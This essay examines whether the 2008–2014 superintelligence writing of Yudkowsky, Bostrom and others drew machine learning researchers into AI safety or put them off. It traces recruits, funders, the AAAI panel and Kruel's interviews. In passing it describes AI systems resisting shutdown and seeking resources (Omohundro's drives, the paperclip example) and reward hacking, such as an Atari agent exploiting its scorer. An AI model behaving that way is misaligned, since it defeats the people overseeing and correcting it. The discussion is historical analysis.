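# Did the Superintelligence Writing of 2008–2014 Help or Hinder the Recruitment of Machine Learning Researchers?

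## What was written between 2008 and 2014, and for whom

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that improve at a task by learning from data, and it has produced nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Between 2008 and 2014, a small group of writers, most of whom worked outside machine learning, argued in blog posts, essays, papers and popular books that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. They used the term to mean an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task. This early writing also includes a long series of blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prolific of the group, began in 2006.

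At that time only a handful of people did research on preventing such a catastrophe. AI companies and universities now employ safety researchers, who aim to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Many of them work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Some people credit the early writing with bringing in the field's founders. Others think it made the subject look like science fiction and kept serious researchers away, so that safety research started later and smaller than it could have. The writing may also have made little difference, because researchers would have moved into the field anyway when AI systems improved.

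The question is hard to answer because the evidence is lopsided. Someone who read a blog post and built a career on it will often say so in an interview or online. Someone who found the same post silly and went back to improving a speech recogniser has no reason to write about it. This is selection bias, the error that arises when a sample leaves out people whose answers would differ. If the writing attracted a hundred researchers, we could see the same hundred grateful testimonies whether it repelled ten others or a thousand.

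Testimonies may overstate even the number of researchers recruited through the early writing, because a person may credit a book with a career that a colleague or the next startling AI system would have prompted a year later. The number that matters is how many people would not have entered safety research without that writing, and testimonies alone cannot establish it.

### The works

The oldest part of the early writing is the Sequences, essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009 on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. They are called that because about half of them fell into themed groups, according to the Alignment Forum's *Original sequences*. The essays are mainly about human reasoning and its errors. The edited collection, Yudkowsky's *Rationality: A-Z*, is a long introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong and several organisations close to it. According to the EA Forum,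 Yudkowsky founded the LessWrong forum in March 2009 and seeded it with his own posts. In 2000 he had founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky's main academic statement on the danger of AI is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He had a draft by 31 August 2006, the date on MIRI's Korean translation. He opens the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it.

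In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper in which he described the tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system and argued that a system with harmless goals could still do harm unless its designers took care. Late that year the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their blog whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". MIRI later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

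From 2010 Yudkowsky also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online serial in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. That year the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for runaway machine intelligence, premise by premise, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal later published replies, several from established AI researchers. Drew McDermott doubted that the conclusion followed, Jürgen Schmidhuber complained that philosophers had not kept up with technical work on self-improving programs, and Marcus Hutter took the idea seriously and asked how such an event would look from inside and from outside. Hutter and Schmidhuber had worked on general theories of machine intelligence for years, so their willingness to reply is weak evidence of interest among their colleagues.

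The period ended with two books for a wider public. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, published *Our Final Invention* in 2013, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) treat Bostrom's book as the culmination of the era. They note its media coverage and the praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, but say only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding.

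### Three claims in common

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, cites him for it. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

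The conclusion holds only if each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and Hanson attacked that condition. He imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help it build better tools, and which keeps its improvements to itself until it can take over the world. He compared it to a real team, led by the engineer Douglas Engelbart in the 1960s, that built tools for building better tools and invented the computer mouse in the process. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson explained this by arguing that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so we should not expect one small team or one AI to get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and the human brain, which did take over, largely to how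 quickly each one's output fed into its next round of improvement.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Whatever its goal, an AI system cannot reach it if someone switches the system off, and can usually reach it better with more resources. Omohundro listed self-protection, resource acquisition and self-improvement among his "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom's well-known illustration is a superintelligence whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible and which converts the Earth into a paperclip factory. Limiting the task does not obviously help. A system told to make one million paperclips and then stop can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to go on counting, with as much equipment as it can get.

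Bostrom argued that any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal, a claim he named the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He was arguing against the common reassurance that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also be wise enough not to want to.

Together, the claims describe a system that quickly becomes very powerful, has reasons to resist correction, and will not necessarily be kind just because it is intelligent. They also treat AI systems as agents that maximise expected utility, though Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species so far, do not obviously behave that way. The argument involves no learning algorithm or dataset, and Bostrom deliberately defined superintelligence without specifying how it would be implemented. This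 made the case easy to follow for mathematicians and philosophers with no background in machine learning, but it gave machine learning researchers very little to test experimentally.

### Whom the authors hoped to reach

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the Singularity Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Recruiting machine learning researchers was at most one means to that aim, and for most of the period the institute favoured others.

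In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), Yudkowsky recalls that he first tried promoting the cause directly, but the institute bogged down for years. He gave up on that approach and turned to creating "rationalists", people with enough practice in reasoning to see the case. He expected that many of them would not take up his own project, and he was content with that. The Sequences were for anybody willing to think harder, not for AI researchers in particular.

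Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, was more specific in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He explained that the institute aimed its recruiting at the young because they are more open to radical ideas, have no career or status to defend yet, and (he thought) invent new mathematics more readily. He rated the Harry Potter serial one of the best recruiting tools, since a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it. The institute planned to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading departments, and it was setting up a summer programme for mathematically gifted school pupils at a cost of roughly $30,000. When a reader asked whether the institute would turn away an eminent physicist of sixty, the reply was that of course it would not, but that young people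 were the target.

Muehlhauser's *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) describes the ideal recruit. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions, on the whole, benefit humanity. The people who would build it needed mathematical skill at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, altruism, and enough commitment to turn down offers from Google or a hedge fund. Muehlhauser suspected that almost no such people existed, so the institute would have to create them. It would find people with the mathematical ability, which he took to be nearly fixed, teach them about AI risk and rationality, keep the few who became deeply committed, and try out the best for three months. His criteria do not include experience of building learning systems.

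The institute invited young people to join, but it hoped established researchers would grow more cautious about their own research. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, proposed conversations and introductory papers for people whose work bore on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that humans can do. He named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram. As precedents, the institute was studying scientists such as Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project, and Paul Berg, who took part in a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA work. Because the plan did not aim to recruit professors, it can't fairly be blamed for failing to do so, though one can ask whether it was the right plan.

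In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who both went on to careers in machine learning. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky asked whether MIRI was gathering the right community. Yudkowsky said he wanted people who would do research more than people who would influence others, and that he had never had much hope of handing a set of safety results to a future AGI project that had not cared about safety from the start. Steinhardt was unsure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

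In the same conversation, Muehlhauser guessed that the quickest route to AGI was some massive kluge of machine learning and other narrow methods. MIRI's leaders expected machine learning to matter but still looked for recruits in other fields, probably because Yudkowsky was pessimistic about adding safety to a system whose builders had ignored it. A few months later, MIRI (2014) was advertising, "as always", for mathematics researchers, whose first step was to apply for a workshop.

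Muehlhauser said in his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that the institute's shortage of journal papers had been his largest concern about it until he learned why it did not push harder for them. Not everyone on LessWrong agreed with this approach. One contributor, in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, supposed that a hundred good safety papers in the right machine learning and computer science journals would persuade a large group of unconvinced researchers, and observed that no such papers existed. In a 2011 thread on the institute's perceived lack of rigour, another contributor reported that Chalmers thought its work on decision theory was a major advance and was frustrated that academics in that area had not heard more about it.

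In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wrote for an earlier version of himself and concedes that this could be a narrow group. Some authors did speak to people trying to build AI. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says he gave his 2008 talk at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, at the University of Memphis, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom spoke at later conferences in the same series, in 2011 and 2012. These audiences had already accepted the premise that most of the profession avoided.

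### Machine learning before and after 2012

In 2008 machine learning was a practical and fairly modest discipline. A typical paper offered a better method for a bounded task, such as filtering spam or labelling photographs, and showed the gain on a standard dataset. Neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain, were out of fashion. Few people in the mainstream said they were aiming at AGI. AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had promised human-level machines within a generation. The machines did not appear, and funders twice withdrew, in periods known as AI winters. Yudkowsky himself notes in his 2008 chapter that AI had a bad name for making grand promises and not keeping them.

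AGI still carried a stigma in 2014. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Bloomberg that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project (Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder*). His remark should be discounted somewhat, because founders enjoy recalling that nobody believed in them and he was speaking a decade later. But by his account people avoided him even though he wanted to build AGI, so some of the cool reception of the early writing must have come from the subject itself, and a cheerful book about AGI would have met it too.

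In 2012, better hardware let researchers train neural networks with many layers, an approach called deep learning. AlexNet, which Ilya Sutskever helped build, won the leading image-recognition contest that year by a wide margin. Systems that played Atari games at human level followed. Burden and colleagues reproduce an estimate that the computation behind leading systems doubled about every two years until around 2010, and every 5.7 months after that.

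Nearly all of the early writing predates AlexNet (2012), except for Barrat's and Bostrom's books. *Superintelligence* reached readers just as machine learning researchers were discovering how much their methods could do, so timing alone doesn't show whether Bostrom or AlexNet alarmed a particular researcher.

### Students, established researchers and the stages of recruitment

The same text can have opposite effects on a student still choosing a career and on an established researcher. A student who takes up an odd subject risks a few years, while an established researcher risks grants and colleagues' good opinion, and would weigh an argument about paperclips against existing views on what AI can and cannot do. Muehlhauser's reasons for preferring the young are similar. The writing may have attracted students but failed to persuade professors, in which case an overall verdict of "helped"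 or "hindered" would hide the more useful finding.

Recruitment also happens in stages. People hear the argument, some of them agree that the problem matters, some of those change what they work on, and a few go on to bring in others. Recruitment proper is the third stage, the move into safety research. A bestseller can spread the argument widely while doing very little to move people into safety research, and a researcher can agree that superintelligence is a serious worry without changing what they work on. A small number of people can make a large difference at the last stage, since one professor who changes subject may train a dozen students, and repelling one professor also does the most damage there.

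The stages also take time. When a commenter on Muehlhauser's plan pointed out that recruits from mathematical olympiads would need another five to ten years before they could do basic research, the reply was that this left time to get them interested in rationality and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). On that estimate, a seventeen-year-old who found the Harry Potter serial in 2012 would have started research between 2017 and 2022, after deep learning had transformed the field.

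## The case that the writing drew in the first safety researchers and their funders

People who credit the early writing with founding the field argue that it reached a few people years before anything else would have, and that those few wrote the first papers, set up organisations and found the money that let others follow. This argument does not require the writing to have persuaded many machine learning researchers. Some of these early readers were students or young programmers who read Yudkowsky and changed careers. Others were rich, or advised the rich, and paid for conferences and grants that reached professors who had never read LessWrong.

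### Readers who became researchers

The fullest account comes from Nate Soares, in *On saving the world*. Soares had studied economics and computer science, and since his early teens he had been trying to design a better system of government. While working as a software engineer at Google, he spent his evenings on a website meant to teach clear thinking, and while researching it he kept finding articles that made his points better than he did. These were the Sequences, which he read to improve his own reasoning, not suspecting that their author had a cause. When he understood the argument about an intelligence explosion, he decided it mattered more than his own project.

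By his own account, Soares had never thought about existential risk before then. Because Yudkowsky had introduced him to the problem, he expected to be biased towards Yudkowsky's view of it, so he spent many months trying to work out from scratch what most needed doing. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. In June 2015 he told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that he had just become MIRI's executive director.

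This is almost exactly the path Yudkowsky had planned when he gave up direct appeals and turned to teaching people to reason. Soares recognised the method, long detours that prepared readers for a conclusion they would otherwise have rejected at once, because he had been attempting the same thing with his politics. But he did not become a machine learning researcher. MIRI worked mostly on problems in logic, and a Google engineer who moves there is a recruit to safety research but not from machine learning.

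Jan Leike, who went into machine learning, said in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that he became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012. He was then a master's student working on software verification, wondering what to do with his career and "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". He named no text there, but TIME later reported that he had thought about alignment ever since reading Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose forecasts of superhuman machines are much more optimistic than Yudkowsky's.

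Leike then came across AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal AI agent, and moved to Australia to write his doctorate with Hutter. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its world, gives simpler programs more weight, and searches all sequences of actions for the one with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers can prove theorems about it. Leike proved that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice in its definition. AIXI also assumes that some program could simulate its surroundings, but no program can simulate AIXI, so it cannot reason properly about a world that contains another agent like itself. Leike and his collaborators at MIRI described a variant that can, and agents of this kind eventually learn to predict one another.

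He then spent six months at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, before joining DeepMind's small safety team. He dates his entry into the field to before the deep learning revolution, so progress in AI can't explain it. But when DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari games and then beat a Go champion, he concluded that theory was the wrong tool and switched to experiments. He also complained to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that people who care about the far future tend to be "very alarmist about it".

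Of these recruits, Victoria Krakovna came closest to being a machine learning researcher, since she was already doing a doctorate spanning statistics and machine learning when she changed direction. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she recalls that in graduate school she got involved in the rationality community, which had formed around LessWrong and its sister blogs, and became convinced that AI safety mattered. She later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. Organising its events introduced her to AI researchers and turned her thesis towards interpretability, the study of how trained systems produce their outputs. After her doctorate she joined DeepMind's safety team. She credits the community rather than any particular text, so the writing was at most an indirect cause, though the community would hardly have existed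 without it.

Neel Nanda's career roughly followed the timetable that Muehlhauser's critics had predicted for a teenage recruit. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said that he read the Harry Potter serial at 14, spent time on LessWrong, and found that the early arguments about AI safety "just kind of made sense". He did nothing about them for years, thinking that alignment might matter in a century and that people working on it were only proving useless theorems. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, graduated in 2020 and nearly went into finance. At the last minute he realized that he had no good reason for avoiding alignment and had never checked what working on it involved.

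According to his website, Nanda spent the next year finding out, in stints at the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. He went on to the AI company Anthropic, where he worked under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and to DeepMind. Besides the serial and LessWrong, he credits friends in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to do as much good as they can. Of the stages of recruitment, the writing got Nanda to agree, at about 14, but not to change his work, and his low opinion of its authors' research helped to keep him away.

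Recruits like these also bring in others. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, credits Nanda with mentoring about fifty people in four years, about seven of whom now do important work at leading AI companies. Krakovna says that much of the credit for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, taking AI risk seriously belongs to a colleague who, as a doctoral student, talked with him about alignment many times. She does not explain how the colleague became interested in the subject, so her account does not show that the early writing influenced Bengio.

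### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". All six worked or studied at places that machine learning researchers respected, including Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and the paper did a great deal to make safety an ordinary topic in the field. If the early writing helped bring about the paper, that is much stronger evidence for the writing's value to recruitment than a handful of personal stories.

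Almost everything in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would have fit in at a machine learning conference. Its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it. Its owner cannot check every job, so it has to behave well with only occasional feedback. It should try out new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in a socket, and notice when habits learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor. For each problem, the paper proposes experiments that a graduate student could run.

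"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explicitly distances itself from the early writing. It observes that much public discussion of AI accidents has concerned extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, and cites Bostrom's book as the example. It argues that people can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which tend to produce imprecise speculation.

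Yet several of them knew the early writers' arguments firsthand. Amodei and Steinhardt had taken part in the October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, and Christiano had written a paper on logic and truth with Yudkowsky that same year. By August 2015 Amodei and Steinhardt were scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists research that the two recommended. This included making algorithms better at learning values and goals, so that nobody has to write these out by hand, and work on calibration, which means that a system's confidence should match how often it is right. The first turns Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's worry about badly specified goals into a machine learning task, and both relate to problems in the 2016 paper.

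A year later Christiano and Amodei joined Leike, Shane Legg and two others on an experiment that made the task concrete. As Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris, a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. One program learns to predict these choices and turns its predictions into a score. Another learns the movements that earn the highest score. The robot learned to do a backflip this way, though a backflip is very hard to specify in code.

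The method also failed if people stopped giving feedback while the robot was still learning. The robot drifted into movements unlike any that people had judged, and the scoring program went on scoring them with full confidence. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that an agent trained with a similar method on the Atari game *Hero* learned to stand next to a spider, start shooting and turn away. The scoring program treated the shot as about to hit, and because the spider survived, the agent could collect the points again. Bostrom's paperclip factory depends on the same gap between the objective that people specify and the one they mean, and here researchers could measure that gap on a desktop computer.

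None of this shows what first interested Amodei or Steinhardt in the subject. Someone could attend a meeting about MIRI's strategy after reading the Sequences or after coming to machine learning's risks some other way. The other three authors lack even that connection. The paper does support a narrower claim, that the early writing helped to create a circle in which people with machine learning skills discussed the problem seriously, and that some of them then restated it for their colleagues. A critic can fairly reply that if the original version had appealed to machine learning researchers, nobody would have needed to leave superintelligence out of the restatement.

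### Money and meetings

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, had sold his shares by 2005. In a conversation published by the online magazine Edge, he recalls that in 2009 a lawsuit between Skype's founders and its new owners left him on the opposite side from his own employer and with little to do. He looked for other important problems, found Yudkowsky's writings, and was struck by the argument that AI will not turn out well by default. He met Yudkowsky that year and began to donate. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and the Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark leads and which Krakovna also helped to found.

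Tallinn thought his reputation was worth as much as his money. He put the arguments in his own words and used what he calls his street credibility to get them heard. He admits that such arguments tend to attract cranks, especially early on, so it helped to have a well-known engineer repeat them soberly. Tallinn, a physicist by training, also remarks that physicists are over-represented among the people he supports, as one might expect with an argument that people can follow without knowing any machine learning.

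The Future of Life Institute became the main link between the early writing and university researchers. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with the people who had been writing about the risks. Afterwards, an open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk gave the institute $10 million to distribute. GiveWell put the annual budgets of the two leading organisations, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift was about five times their combined annual spending.

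That July the institute announced a first round of about $7 million for 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, with Open Philanthropy adding a little over $1 million to Musk's money. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy led by Bostrom. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received a grant, and so did professors who had played no part in the early writing, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon, who proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. The programme also supported Christiano, according to the acknowledgements in "Concrete Problems".

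A grant does not show that its recipient changed subject. The call for proposals covered proofs that software behaves as specified, computer security, liability law, the ethics of driverless cars and labour market forecasts, so plenty of academics could apply without taking superintelligence seriously or changing their plans much. The grants may still have influenced people who did not receive them. Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, thought that nobody had taken research on long-term risk seriously before *Superintelligence*, and suggested that grants such as the institute's make the subject look like a credible one to work on. He was a young AI researcher in Zürich writing for a newsletter of computing's main professional society, so he was at least close to the people whose opinion he described.

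The open letter is harder to interpret. GiveWell noted that mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to the risks before it appeared. But the letter was broad, loss of control over advanced AI was one topic among many in the attached research document, and GiveWell did not know whether the signatories believed in that particular risk. It argued that this hardly mattered. If they did, their support was a reason for concern, and if they didn't, so was their signing without comment, because it showed that they had not thought about the question. This argument is too convenient, because it counts every signature in favor of GiveWell's view whatever the signatory meant, and so it does not show how many researchers the conference won over.

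### Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky is the best-documented convert among the funders. His 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes the change. People from the Overcoming Bias circle introduced him to Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He enjoyed the blog, found the subject fascinating, and accepted that very powerful AI was possible and was not guaranteed to share human values.

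He held back because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. He assumed that computer scientists had strong objections they weren't bothering to write down. He was also put off by MIRI's staff, who seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, and by the many supporters who told him that even a minuscule chance of success would make MIRI the best charity in the world.

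In 2012 Karnofsky published his criticisms of MIRI at length on LessWrong, and proposed what the missing objection to its case might be. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an agent that decides on actions and carries them out. Karnofsky thought it could just as well be a tool that works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, as a route planner suggests a road without driving the car. His friends in technical jobs found the idea natural, and no MIRI supporter gave him a good reason to reject it.

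Karnofsky became less confident that there was a hidden objection after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions or afraid of looking unserious by discussing them, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing them. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though stated more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, it drew considerable praise, Russell agreed publicly that there was a problem, and the critics' arguments struck Karnofsky as weak. None of the AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. The Puerto Rico conference settled the question for him.

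Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to look for a community of experts, because no branch of computer science studied the question and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants, and in 2016 Karnofsky called the subject an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. That year Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to a new centre under Russell at Berkeley, and in 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI. People dispute whether the OpenAI grant was a success, because OpenAI itself works on advanced AI.

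Karnofsky's story is strong evidence that *Superintelligence* influenced funding, and weaker evidence that the rest of the early writing did. He had known the arguments for seven years, from the people who made them, but they didn't persuade him until respected outsiders responded to Bostrom's version. His friends also told him that many points in the book were new to their colleagues in AI and machine learning. If that is right, six or more years of blog posts had barely reached the profession. He says he changed his mind partly because progress in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

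### Would they have come anyway?

People tend to remember their careers as more orderly than they were, and may credit a book with a change that came from many half-forgotten conversations. Soares's account is less prone to this error because he wrote it while he still worked at Google, within a year or so of the events. Karnofsky's is too, because he could check his memory against a note from 2011, his 2012 criticism and a statement from June 2014, all public. Leike's account is vaguer. He spoke in 2019 about things he had read seven years earlier, and the mention of Yudkowsky comes from a journalist's summary.

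The more serious doubt is that the writing may mostly have found people who were already looking for something like it, in which case a different book might have done as well. Soares had wanted to save the world since his early teens, long before he read Yudkowsky, and people like him may be bound to find some enormous problem sooner or later. Sonia Joseph, who read the Harry Potter serial four times in her teens and then sought out Yudkowsky's other work, says in the Bloomberg Businessweek article *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* that it "very much appeals to smart outsiders".

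Soares and Tallinn probably would not have entered the field, or funded it, without the writing, because in 2009 or 2012 there was not much else for them to find. A student who worried about advanced AI could read Kurzweil, who was not very worried, or Hutter's mathematics, which was not meant as a warning. Without the Sequences, LessWrong and MIRI, it's hard to see who would have told Soares or Tallinn about the problem. Krakovna probably would not have entered the field either, since the community that convinced her would not have existed.

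The argument is weaker for people who arrived later. By 2020 both DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams, language models were improving fast, and a Cambridge mathematician like Nanda could have learned about alignment from a job advertisement. The writing may have given him little more than a head start of a few years. Open Philanthropy surveyed a larger group in 2020 about what had influenced them, but its survey also left out anyone the writing had put off.

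Musk is also a doubtful example. In June 2014, a few weeks before *Superintelligence* was published, he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on the technology, and he brought up *The Terminator*. So he did not get the worry from Bostrom, though the book may have made it more precise. He gave $10 million to the institute that Tallinn and Krakovna had helped to found. Without it, he would perhaps have funded a laboratory of his own instead, as he did later in 2015 when he helped to found OpenAI.

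The supply of researchers that the case describes also included too few of the people machine learning teams most wanted. In 2018, four years after *Superintelligence*, Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind's safety team wanted to hire more people with a doctorate in machine learning but could not find enough who were also keen on safety. He thought the shortage of people was much worse than the shortage of money. He also saw newcomers rush into safety research before they had learned how to do research, and noticed that those who tried to work on it independently early on tended not to succeed.

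## The case that the writing made the subject look unserious

The early writing may have helped cause the shortage that Leike described in 2018. On this view, machine learning researchers first heard of dangerous AI from bloggers, futurists and celebrities, in terms that reminded them of films, and they dismissed it as science fiction. Professors who might have taken up the subject in 2010 and trained students in it did not. Some of the best-known researchers then mocked it in public, so when deep learning made the danger easier to study, they had a position to defend and their students had a reason to keep quiet.

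Established researchers dismissed the subject, often scornfully, during the period and afterwards. It is much harder to show that they were dismissing the early writing in particular, or that any of them would otherwise have worked on safety.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel of leading AI researchers to think about the long-term effects of their work, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the future. After several months of emails and calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

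In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel felt "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. In the panel's view, futurists, science fiction writers and the public focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary problems of using AI. The panel suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman contrasted the urgency of 1975 with the situation in their own field, where scientists openly called progress somewhat disappointing.

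Horvitz was blunter with the press. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said that "technologists are replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. He had felt that AAAI would eventually have to make some statement, given the "rising voice of the technorati". A doctoral student reading this would have learned that the president of the field's main society thought talk of superintelligence resembled religious belief.

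But Horvitz and Selman name Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov in their report, and do not mention Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom. The newspaper traces the idea from Good through Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, to Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* had come out in 2005. Yudkowsky was still writing the Sequences when the panel met. Leading researchers therefore found the subject unserious before the early writing could have done much to its reputation. The early writers can fairly be blamed for not distancing themselves more from Kurzweil. Their organisation kept the name Singularity Institute until 2013, and in the summer of 2009 a separate Singularity University began offering courses inspired by Kurzweil's ideas.

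The panel was also more open-minded than Horvitz's remark suggests. Its members wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on its likelihood. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, told the newspaper that he went in thinking Kurzweil's predictions were far off and came out wanting to be more outspoken, though mostly about the personal data that companies collect.

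Selman's recollections are the best evidence for the view that the people giving the warnings did harm. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years later, he recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel had found them "too alarmist". These complaints are about the speakers and their tone rather than their argument. However, he attributed the later change of mood among AI researchers mainly to computers having begun to see and hear.

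### Kruel's emails

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked experts what they thought of the risk. He published their answers from 2011 to 2013, according to Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. He told them by email that he was not a journalist or an academic and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog". Thirty-seven people answered, by the count in AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. They were not a random sample, because Kruel wrote to well-known researchers, people he found by searching for terms such as AIXI, and anyone others suggested.

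He asked when the experts expected AI to match humans, and how likely such an AI was to modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours, days or five years. He also asked how likely human extinction was if somebody built a self-modifying AI that was "not provably non-dangerous". That phrase reflects the Singularity Institute's view of mathematical proof as the natural standard of safety. Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, objected that little is provable outside mathematics.

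Most respondents apparently found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes, a veteran of AI research, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Paul Cohen said "near zero", and Brandon Rohrer put the probability below 1%. Yet among the twenty people who gave a full set of dates, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035. That is not far from what many safety researchers believed, but they disagreed about what would happen after human-level AI arrived.

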